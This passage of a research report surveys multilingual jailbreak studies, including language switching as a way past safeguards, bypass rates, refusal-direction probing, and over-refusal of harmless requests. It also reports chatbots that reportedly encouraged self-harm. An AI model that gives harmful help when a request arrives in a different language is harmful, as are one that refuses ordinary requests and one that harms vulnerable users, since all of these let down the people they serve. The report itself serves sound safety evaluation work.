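American courts are considering whether Meta is liable for scam adverts. Three users who sued in September allege that the company helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency adverts (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). Another case involves a dispute over Section 230, the law that generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Some of these cases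 may fail, and a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissing one of them "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

If the EU requires checks, 27 countries will become harder for scammers to target at the same time. The Taiwanese evidence implies that scam adverts will then increase in countries that have no checks but are targeted by the same campaigns. Researchers could test this by sampling adverts in those countries before and after the change, using searches that Meta's staff could not predict.

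## Chatbot safety tests across languages

People who misuse chatbots can pick a language with weak safeguards, much as scammers can reach victims through countries where Meta does not check advertisers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), by Deng and colleagues, distinguishes this deliberate misuse from an unintentional risk, in which speakers of a poorly covered language get more harmful answers when they use it with a chatbot. Unintentional harm should cluster among those speakers, but harm from deliberate misuse may not, because someone who uses Swahili to get help with a fraud may have victims in Canada.

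### Which languages get research and tests

A review of nearly 300 papers on language-model safety from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024 found that the vast majority dealt with English-language models. Mandarin Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research. Most other languages appeared only as one of several in a multilingual test. The imbalance grew over the five years.

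*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard test sets) published since 2019. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that test general ability. The ability benchmarks were included partly as examples of method, so their share may be unusually high. The review found few or no benchmarks for Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali have their own safety benchmarks, mostly where an institution decided to fund one.

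Many of these benchmarks start from English. MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built and others still use, consists of 315 English requests and their translations into nine languages. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks also do not account for dialects or for people mixing languages, which can hide failures. In one Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and two other local languages.

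The industry's own account is similar. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, acknowledges that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, when it does, covers a handful of high-resource ones. Most multilingual benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests of whether a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. AILuminate, a widely used industry benchmark, covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned.

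Guard models screen a chatbot's requests and answers. Sabadin and colleagues note that the reported coverage is now 17 languages for one such model and 119 for another. But much of the models' multilingual training data is machine-translated English, and independent tests have found weaker performance than the language counts suggest.

Developers do not publish what they spend on safety in each language, so researchers usually substitute a language's share of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, or its number of Wikipedia articles. Both measure how much text exists, not the gap in investment. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers and counts as low-resource. A language with the same amount of text but 230,000 speakers would get the same rank, even though it would have a thousand times as much text per speaker.

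Stand-ins for investment, such as the amount of web text in a language, can also miss which languages a company chose to cover. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singapore test of Amazon's commercial filter, AWS Bedrock Guardrails. On a scale where 100% is perfect detection, the filter scored 66.5% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.06% in Chinese. Chinese has an enormous amount of web text, so ranking languages by web text would not have predicted this failure.

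### Results from 2023 to mid-2026

Early results fitted the prediction well. In a preliminary test, Deng and colleagues found that the average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to 55% as a language's resources fell. On the full MultiJail set, harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Sabadin and colleagues describe another 2023 study in which translation into low-resource languages raised the failure rate of GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Companies have since replaced the chatbots in these studies, so the figures describe past systems.

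Later tests mostly found smaller gaps. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the ten-language exercise described earlier, in which government AI safety institutes sent up to 699 requests per language to the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. One model officially supports several languages, including French, Mandarin and Japanese, while the other officially supports only English.

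Both models scored within roughly 10–15% of their English results in all ten languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Kiswahili, so a language's resources alone did not explain the gap. Attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions succeeded most often, while safeguards against copyright violations and plagiarism were the most reliable.

The institutes' measure is broader than an unsafe-response rate, because an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some of the requests were harmless. The models produced more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so part of the lag may come from bad writing. The institutes used a single run in each language, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar results.

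Other researchers have found much more variation between languages. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. It labelled 18.7% unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, so if none of those led to unsafe answers, the rate for the other prompts would be about 25%.

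In the study, a model's 12 answers to the same prompt, one per language, all got the same label only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across all 12 languages is a demanding standard, so this low rate doesn't mean the labels were close to random. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Some of the disagreement must also come from the labeling, since GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

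The models in *IndicSafe* differed greatly in safety. Two small ones, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B, gave unsafe answers to 49.5% and 45.5% of prompts, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini. By contrast, the share of safe answers varied by about 17% between languages.

In September 2026 Gaikwad reported a modest gap between English and five other languages. With copyright requests excluded, the small open model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests and 35 of the 375 in the other languages (9.3%). Because there were only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. Gaikwad considers the fall from 79% in 2023 consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, but the two tests used different models and requests, so training may not explain all of it.

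### October 2026: very large gaps and very small ones

Several studies from October 2026 found weaker AI safeguards in some languages than in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and 92% in Tajik. Most of the six models in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also refused less often in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) describes an audit of antisemitism on four platforms that likewise found worse safeguards in Persian.

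*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports unsafe-response rates for eight open models that suggest a different pattern. The table summarises these rates for ten languages: Albanian, Amharic, Arabic, Bengali, Bulgarian, Chinese, Croatian, Czech, Danish and Dutch.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% (Croatian, Danish) | 0.9% (Amharic) |
| gpt-oss | 0.5% | 0.3% (Arabic, Czech) | 0.9% (Amharic) |
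| Apertus-1.5-8B | 2.8% | 1.3% (Chinese) | 6.7% (Amharic) |
| Gemma-31B | 3.5% | 2.3% (Danish, Dutch) | 6.8% (Chinese) |
| Llama-70B | 5.7% | 1.2% (Dutch) | 12.2% (Chinese) |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 7.5% (Danish) | 15.0% (Chinese) |
| Olmo-32B | 10.7% | 3.9% (Amharic) | 17.6% (Albanian) |
| Apertus-70B | 14.1% | 7.9% (Arabic) | 20.6% (Bulgarian) |

Qwen-27B and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, had unsafe-response rates below 1% in each of these languages. Amharic and Chinese were each the worst language for three models, although Chinese has far more web text. Averaged across the eight models, the rates for the languages range only from 4.6% (Danish) to 7.8% (Albanian), while the rates for the models range from 0.3% to 14.1%. In this table, the model is therefore a much better predictor of the unsafe-response rate than the language.

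The rates exclude answers too garbled to score. Apertus-70B repeated itself on most Amharic requests, so its 9.0% rate in Amharic comes from a small and unrepresentative set of answers.

The study with the most languages is Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone looked only at requests that a model had handled safely in English:

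bypass rate = unsafe answers in the other language ÷ requests handled safely in English

Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models.

This measure separates failures caused by switching language from requests that the model would also have answered harmfully in English. But it can only make the other language look less safe than English, since the English rate is zero by definition. Even a model that was less safe in English than in Swahili would have a positive bypass rate in Swahili.

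Random variation can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time in every language, purely by chance. It would still fail in Swahili on 20% of the requests it happened to handle safely in English, even though the language made no difference. When Migone tried three ways of choosing which English answers to count as safe, nine of the ten models changed rank, although their answers were the same each time.

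Migone also warns that the languages with the most failures tended to have degraded translations. A garbled request may no longer be harmful, or may get a confused reply that a judge misreads, so the ranking of languages could partly reflect translation quality. The differences between models in that ranking held up in every check, which suggests that bad translation isn't the whole explanation.

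Judges can err in the opposite direction. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared a judge's labels for the same answers before and after translation into English. Of 163 answers to requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, the judge marked 46.6% as harmful in the original and 57.1% in translation. If the translations were accurate, a test that judged only the originals would have made the Igbo answers look safer than they were. The same seemed to happen in Lao, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

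### Separating the chatbot, the request and the language

An unsafe-response rate combines failures with different possible causes: the chatbot may be generally unsafe, the request may be hard to handle in any language, or something may have gone wrong in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026).

The researchers put the 315 MultiJail requests to 16 chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, in English and the nine other languages. Most were the companies' smaller and cheaper models. They ran each chatbot at up to four settings that control how random its answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Two people checked a sample of 300 and agreed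 with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93% and 97% of the time.

In the researchers' simulations, one underlying pattern accounted for only 24% of the variation when they collected a single answer per request, compared with 73% when they collected ten. In the real data, answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so a single run is least reliable in these languages, where researchers also know the least.

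Zhang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, so that a student who got harder questions isn't marked down unfairly. Here the chatbots are the students, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

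The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100%, and large negative numbers become nearly 0%. The table lists the meanings of the other terms, with invented values for one request in Bengali.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe this chatbot is in general | 1.0 |
| δ | How much safer (+) or less safe (−) this chatbot is in Bengali than in English | −0.5 |
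| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | −3.0 |
| γ | How much harder Bengali makes requests for all chatbots | 0.5 |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in Bengali, beyond everything else | 3.3 |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones | 1.0 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The example request is for help stealing a car. The chatbot's score in English is 1.0 − (−3.0) = 4.0, which gives a 98% chance of a safe answer. In Bengali, the score without τ is (1.0 − 0.5) − (−3.0 + 0.5) = 3.0, which gives a 95% chance. Including τ reduces the score to −0.3, which gives a 43% chance.

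Nearly all of the fall comes from τ, so the problem lies with this request and not with Bengali in general. The real request got a safe answer 43% of the time in Bengali because, as a native speaker found, the translator had turned a slang term for starting a car without its key into a phrase about warming the car up. Many of the "unsafe" answers may therefore have been ordinary replies to a harmless question. An overall unsafe-response rate for Bengali would have counted them all as failures of the chatbot's safeguards.

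To separate γ from τ, the researchers needed requests that were about equally hard in every language. They chose the 40 whose difficulty seemed to vary least and assumed that most of the other requests also had a τ close to zero. This worked well in simulations where some requests were harder outside English and a similar number were easier. But when half of the requests were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen 40 were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. In the real data, about 59% of the τ values were positive, so the method probably works reasonably well here.

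Some of the results match the languages' resource levels. In two low-resource languages, Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of requests were unusually hard compared with English, against 17–27% in the other seven languages. However, those seven include Bengali, which is also low-resource.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. The effect of bad translation was concentrated in a few extreme cases, such as the car request. This is consistent with Migone's warning, because Migone tested 78 low-resource languages, and translations are likely to be much worse in many of them.

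### Chatbots that were less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the chatbot gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's GPT models showed the expected pattern, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

| Language | Unsafe-response rate, all Grok configurations |
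|---|---|
| English | 22.0% |
| Javanese | 15.4% |
| Swahili | 14.7% |
| Bengali | 12.3% |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave harmful help less often in the other languages because it did not understand the requests. They found that only 2.2% of the answers showed a failure to understand, and leaving those out changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

The count of 22 makes the pattern look broader than it is, because configurations of the same chatbot behave alike. Counting each chatbot once gives 6 out of 16, and 4 of those 6 are versions of Grok. DeepSeek's overall unsafe-response rate was about 3%, so its difference between languages cannot matter much in practice.

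On XSafety, another set of harmful requests, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but they were not all from the same models. This time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. The two tests could therefore give different results on whether a particular chatbot is safer in English.

Requests written in English may lose some of their force in translation. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because XSafety used a different translation method, Google Translate. But both sets of requests rely on translation, so a test with requests written by native speakers would be more convincing.

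Other studies have also found exceptions to the resource pattern. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark in which Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, though more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that also read images, harmful text requests typically succeeded more often in high-resource languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that two small open models both did worse outside English, but in different ways that a single combined score would have hidden.

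### Predicting answers in an unseen language

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict answers they had not used to fit it. They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

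The model's AUC was 0.94 when the researchers hid a random fifth of the data. They then hid one language at a time, fitted the model to the other nine and predicted the answers in the hidden one. The AUC was still 0.875, while simpler methods that relied on each language's past rate did no better than guessing.

This is a real test on new data, but it is not evidence that a language's resources predict harm. The model had no answers in the missing language from which to estimate γ, δ or τ, so its predictions must have come almost entirely from its estimates of which chatbots were safer and which requests were harder. If anything, the result shows how much of the variation is unrelated to language.

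The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so an AUC of 0.875 also doesn't mean that the model could forecast the unsafe-response rate in a new language. If unsafe answers were twice as common in Swahili as the model predicted, but came from the chatbots and requests that the model rated riskiest, the AUC could be just as high.

A very simple method bears more directly on the investment prediction. It predicts each answer using only the average unsafe-response rate for its language, and its AUC on the random fifth of the data was 0.531. This method already ranks the ten languages by their actual unsafe-response rates, so no other ranking of them could do noticeably better. A ranking by amount of web text would therefore also have been barely better than guessing.

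An AUC can look poor even when the differences between languages are important. If half of the answers came from languages with a 5% unsafe-response rate and half from languages with a 15% rate, knowing the language would give an AUC of only about 0.64. An AUC of 0.531 implies smaller differences than that. That figure also combines chatbots with opposite patterns, such as GPT's failures in Javanese and Grok's in English, which partly cancel out. Language may therefore be a better predictor for any one chatbot than for all of them together.

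### Resources and unsafe answers today

A language's low share of web text is a good reason to test a chatbot in that language, but a poor basis for estimating how often the chatbot will give unsafe responses. It predicts unsafe responses best for languages with very little text, such as Tajik and Bashkir, and for models whose safeguards do not carry over well from English. Between languages with moderate and large amounts of text, the choice of chatbot usually matters more than the language, and some chatbots give unsafe responses more often in the language with more text.

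Investment may still make a difference. Qwen-27B and gpt-oss may have done well in Amharic because their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests in many languages. If so, the developers closed the investment gap even though Amharic web text remained scarce, and a ranking by web text would have predicted a problem that spending had already prevented. But the models may instead have carried over what they learned in English, at no extra cost. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without figures on training data by language.

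Companies also often add separate filters to their products, and the Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both. If the filters work best in English, the gap between English and other languages could be wider in the product than in the model. The Forum recommends testing the model and the filters separately.

To test the forecast for chatbots, researchers would need developers to publish how many safety training examples and tests they used in each language. They would also need requests written by native speakers, several chatbot answers to each request, and results for several developers' chatbots, since a ranking of languages that worked for GPT could fail for Grok.

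## Why chatbots fail differently in thinly covered languages

To give a harmful answer, a chatbot usually has to understand the request well enough to help and fail to refuse it. A model learns to understand a language mostly from ordinary text, but it learns to refuse from safety examples, most of which are in English.

share of harmful answers = share of requests understood × share of those not refused

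These invented figures show what can happen when a model learns a language before its safety training reaches it.

| Language | Requests understood | Refused, of those understood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little text | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Some text | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Plenty of text, little safety training | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| English | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Chatbots do the most harm in languages where they are fluent but seldom refuse harmful requests. Ranking languages by investment gap would instead predict the most harm in those with very little training text, where chatbots are mostly useless rather than harmful.

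The peak in harmful answers depends on the model's understanding improving before its refusal does. If the model refused 95% of the harmful requests it understood in every language, no language would have more than 5% harmful answers, and English would be the worst because the model understands the most requests in it. Once a model understands nearly everything in every language, harm is greatest in the languages where refusal is weakest.

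### Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* tested six models with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. More than half of the requests were new and concerned Nigerian topics such as elections and ethnic relations. Native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 answers for harm and for whether the model had understood.

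| Type of request | Harmful: English | Harmful: Pidgin | Harmful: Yoruba | Understood: English | Understood: Pidgin | Understood: Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotypes | 26% | 44% | 26% | 91% | 86% | 50% |
| Harmful instructions | 27% | 27% | 12% | 69% | 60% | 38% |
| Hate and abuse | 22% | 27% | 21% | 77% | 64% | 33% |
| Political manipulation | 29% | 27% | 17% | 76% | 62% | 38% |

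On average, 26% of answers were harmful in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. Cultural stereotypes account for nearly all of the apparent peak in Pidgin. Each figure is based on about 180 answers, so differences of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance.

The models refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, so safety training seems to carry over to Pidgin when the danger is explicit. They refused 18% of requests for stereotypes in English and 9% in Pidgin. The models understood most of the Pidgin requests for stereotypes and rarely refused them, which fits the mechanism well.

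The models refused only about 10% of requests in Yoruba, compared with 36% in English, yet they gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba because their comprehension was so poor. Only 23% of their Yoruba answers seriously engaged with the request, compared with 41% in English. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the question. Aya 101, whose training included Yoruba, answered one request by repeating a Yoruba greeting.

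The two models that understood Yoruba best had very different results. GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of the requests, refused 1% and gave harmful answers to 41%, more than twice its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92%, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%. The other five models almost never refused in Yoruba, and among them harm rose with understanding (a correlation of 0.9). Including Gemini cuts the correlation to 0.25. Five models is a very small sample, but the formula implies this pattern.

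The scores for understanding are rough. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the scorers may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. Gemini's good result may also not hold for later versions. In a very small test with 14 prompts per language, *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 55% in Yoruba.

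### Whether there is a peak

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested understanding separately from harm. Ten models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help someone carry it out. Each model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote its answer. In a separate test, each model summarised the goal of each request in English.

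Four small open models correctly summarised the user's goal for 99% of requests in English, but only 10–48% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Their answers in these four languages were also less often harmful, mainly because of the requests they misunderstood. Excluding copyright requests, the share of harmful answers was about the same for requests the models understood (68% in English and 71% in the four languages), but fell from 64% in English to 54% in the four languages for requests they misunderstood. Even 54% is high, perhaps because a model can pass on dangerous material from a web page without understanding what the user wanted.

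The four closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, understood the requests much better. The table gives their results in two ways. The figures for all requests come from multiplying each model's fetching rate by its share of harmful answers, then averaging.

| Share of answers that were harmful | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, after fetching the page | 64% | 58% | 53% |
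| Closed models, after fetching the page | 47% | 67% | 61% |
| Small models, all requests | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| Closed models, all requests | 18% | 29% | 43% |

When the closed models fetched the page, they did worst in Chinese and Hindi, which fits the prediction that harm peaks in languages the models speak well. But they fetched the page much more often in the four low-resource languages. Across all requests, harm rises steadily as a language's resources fall, without that peak.

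The evidence for the mechanism is therefore better than the evidence for a peak at any particular level of resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, but this doesn't settle whether there is such a peak, because the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, which would include nonsense.

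### Three measurements of refusal inside models

As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new request's harmfulness score is how far it lies along that direction.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) calculated such a direction in each of three open models, using ten high-resource languages. When they removed it, the models refused fewer than 15% of harmful requests in those languages, so the direction affects behaviour. With the direction intact, the models refused an average of 88% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones.

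The scores still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect harm but do not refuse.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) object that the harmless requests in that test were too easy to tell from the harmful ones, since distinguishing a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe takes little understanding. They trained a classifier on the model's internal numbers for English requests and applied it to nine other languages, first with harmless requests unrelated to the harmful ones and then with harmless requests that resembled them.

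| Language | AUC, unrelated requests | AUC, similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

*Results for Qwen2.5-7B. A second model gave a similar pattern.*

Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the decline. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the comparison is flawed because Balani and Panda changed the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. They also describe the 200 harmful requests in the harder test as safe. This is probably a slip, since the test set they used, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe requests.

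Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the strength of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, rather than the ranking of requests. They calculated how much of the difference between the two in English also appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases it was under 10%. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

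### Whether the findings conflict

A weak signal can still reliably rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests in English score 10 on average and harmless ones 0, while the averages in Hausa are 1 and 0. The gap between the averages in Hausa is then 10% of the gap in English. If scores within each Hausa group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the two groups barely overlap and the AUC is nearly 1. If the standard deviation is 5, the AUC is about 0.56. Oppong and colleagues' low percentages are therefore compatible with Aziz and colleagues' high AUCs.

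The negative results are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative signal for Swahili in Qwen2.5 and for Amharic in Llama, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite order in the same languages and model families, but they used different requests and a direction computed from ten languages instead of English alone.

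The choice of layer may also matter. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that in Qwen2.5-14B, the Bashkir and Tajik signals were most similar to the English one at layers other than the one where the English signal worked best. A measurement at one layer could miss them. Running all three methods on the same requests, models and layers would show how much the methods really disagree.

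For now, the most likely explanation is that the signal chatbots use to detect harmful requests is weaker, but still present, in most low-resource languages. It can distinguish obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones, but in a language such as Amharic it may not distinguish a question about building a bomb from one about bomb disposal.

### Refusal of harmless requests

A weak signal can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, much as a poor classifier removes harmless posts. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba, refusing 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. In Swahili, it refused 23% and 9%. Its higher refusal rate for harmful requests in Yoruba therefore doesn't show that it was safer in that language.

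Over-refusal also varies greatly between models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, although refusal rates for such prompts were usually below 10%.

Making a model refuse more readily would stop more harm, but it would also block more harmless requests. How many more depends on how well the model can tell them from harmful ones. The AUCs for similar requests give a rough estimate, if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. To catch two-thirds of harmful requests, a model would also have to refuse about 58% of the similar harmless ones in Amharic, 25% in Swahili and under 1% in French.

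### Errors by automated judges

For most of these results, another language model judged the answers, and such judges may be least reliable in the languages where the tested models are weakest. The Yoruba and Pidgin study used native speakers for this reason. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, native speakers and the model judge gave the same score on a five-point scale for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Nobody checked the judge this way in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

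The judges' errors can make models look safer than they are. Aziz and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 answers, but it wrongly labeled answers as refusals more often than it missed real refusals. In an error analysis of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted about 33 false negatives and 15 false positives. If these were the judge's mistakes and the sample was representative, the true rate of unsafe answers in their study was about 23%, not 18.7%.

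Even an accurate judge can mislead if its only labels are "harmful" and "not harmful", because the second label covers both refusals and unusable answers. When the small models answered requests in Igbo, only 27% of their harmless answers were refusals, compared with 70% in English. Another 71% of the harmless Igbo answers were unusable.

Oppong and colleagues measured refusals without judges by calculating the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". That probability averaged about 1% across the four African languages and 0.2% in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen refused 23%. The two studies did not use identical models and requests, but such a large gap suggests that the phrase method misses most refusals.

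### Which remedy each explanation favours

If models recognise harm but don't act on it, a little safety data in each language could fix much of the problem. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set the score at which a model should refuse. They then strengthened the signal for requests above that score and removed it for the rest. Across the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%.

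The harmless test requests were easy to recognise, so the method might wrongly refuse many more in real use. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the method had detected the harm and strengthened the signal, but the model still answered.

If recognition itself is weak, the model needs better general ability in the language. Balani and Panda suggest changing how models split text, because Qwen splits Telugu into about eight pieces for each English word, compared with one for Mandarin. But general ability doesn't guarantee safety. GPT-4o Mini almost never refused in Yoruba, so its understanding of the language made it more dangerous. Sabadin and colleagues found that larger moderation models were better at separating hate from similar harmless text in nine of eleven languages, but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin script.

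Transferring refusal behavior from English is the cheapest remedy where it works. Adding the English refusal signal to Qwen2.5-14B cut compliance with harmful requests from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Results from Oppong and colleagues suggest that many African languages would need their own safety data.

The model's design may matter too. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) found that Llama and Qwen mix safety signals with signals about which language they are using, so changing one can disturb the other. Gemma keeps them mostly separate. Gemma's refusal rate also fell the least in Aziz and colleagues' tests, from 95% to 70%, but three models are too few to show that the separation was the reason.

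A developer could check which remedy a language needs before paying for it. If the model can't summarise harmful requests in the language, it needs more general training in that language, and extra refusal examples may mostly train it to reject text it can't process. If it can summarise them but can't distinguish them from similar harmless requests, it needs examples of both kinds written by native speakers. If it can already do both tasks, a few dozen examples may be enough.

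## Where AI harms are recorded and where audits find them

Laboratory tests mostly find weaker chatbot safeguards outside English, but many of the best-documented deaths linked to chatbots happened in the United States, where companies concentrate their safety work. A California teenager died of an overdose in May 2025 after reportedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drugs many times. In Florida, Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced a man's delusions before he killed himself that October. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised suicide in conversations with a Colorado man before he died that November.

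Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes these cases, which are all in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses. In the six months to July 2026, the database added 20 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar personal risks. At least nine of these incidents happened in the United States, two in Canada, and one each in Finland, Israel and China.

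This evidence doesn't rule out the investment prediction, even though a ranking by investment gap would have put Americans among the best-protected users. Americans may use chatbots more, or their journalists and courts may record more of the harm. Stronger evidence against the prediction would be safeguards failing just as often in English as in other languages.

### How the databases collect entries

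Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search the news. In November 2026 its home page showed translated notices from a Slovenian medical association and a Japanese city, so the database is not limited to English. But its contents depend heavily on where the editors look.

Kosovo is a good example. After reading about fake videos around the country's election, Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, searched the local press and worked backwards in time. The previous roundup had mentioned one case from Kosovo. The next, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, for May to July, lists at least 15, of which six dated from 2025 and had gone unrecorded for months. The titles of the first 122 entries in that batch give these minimum counts for three countries:

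| Country | Entries | Population | Entries per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 15 | 1.6 million | 94 |
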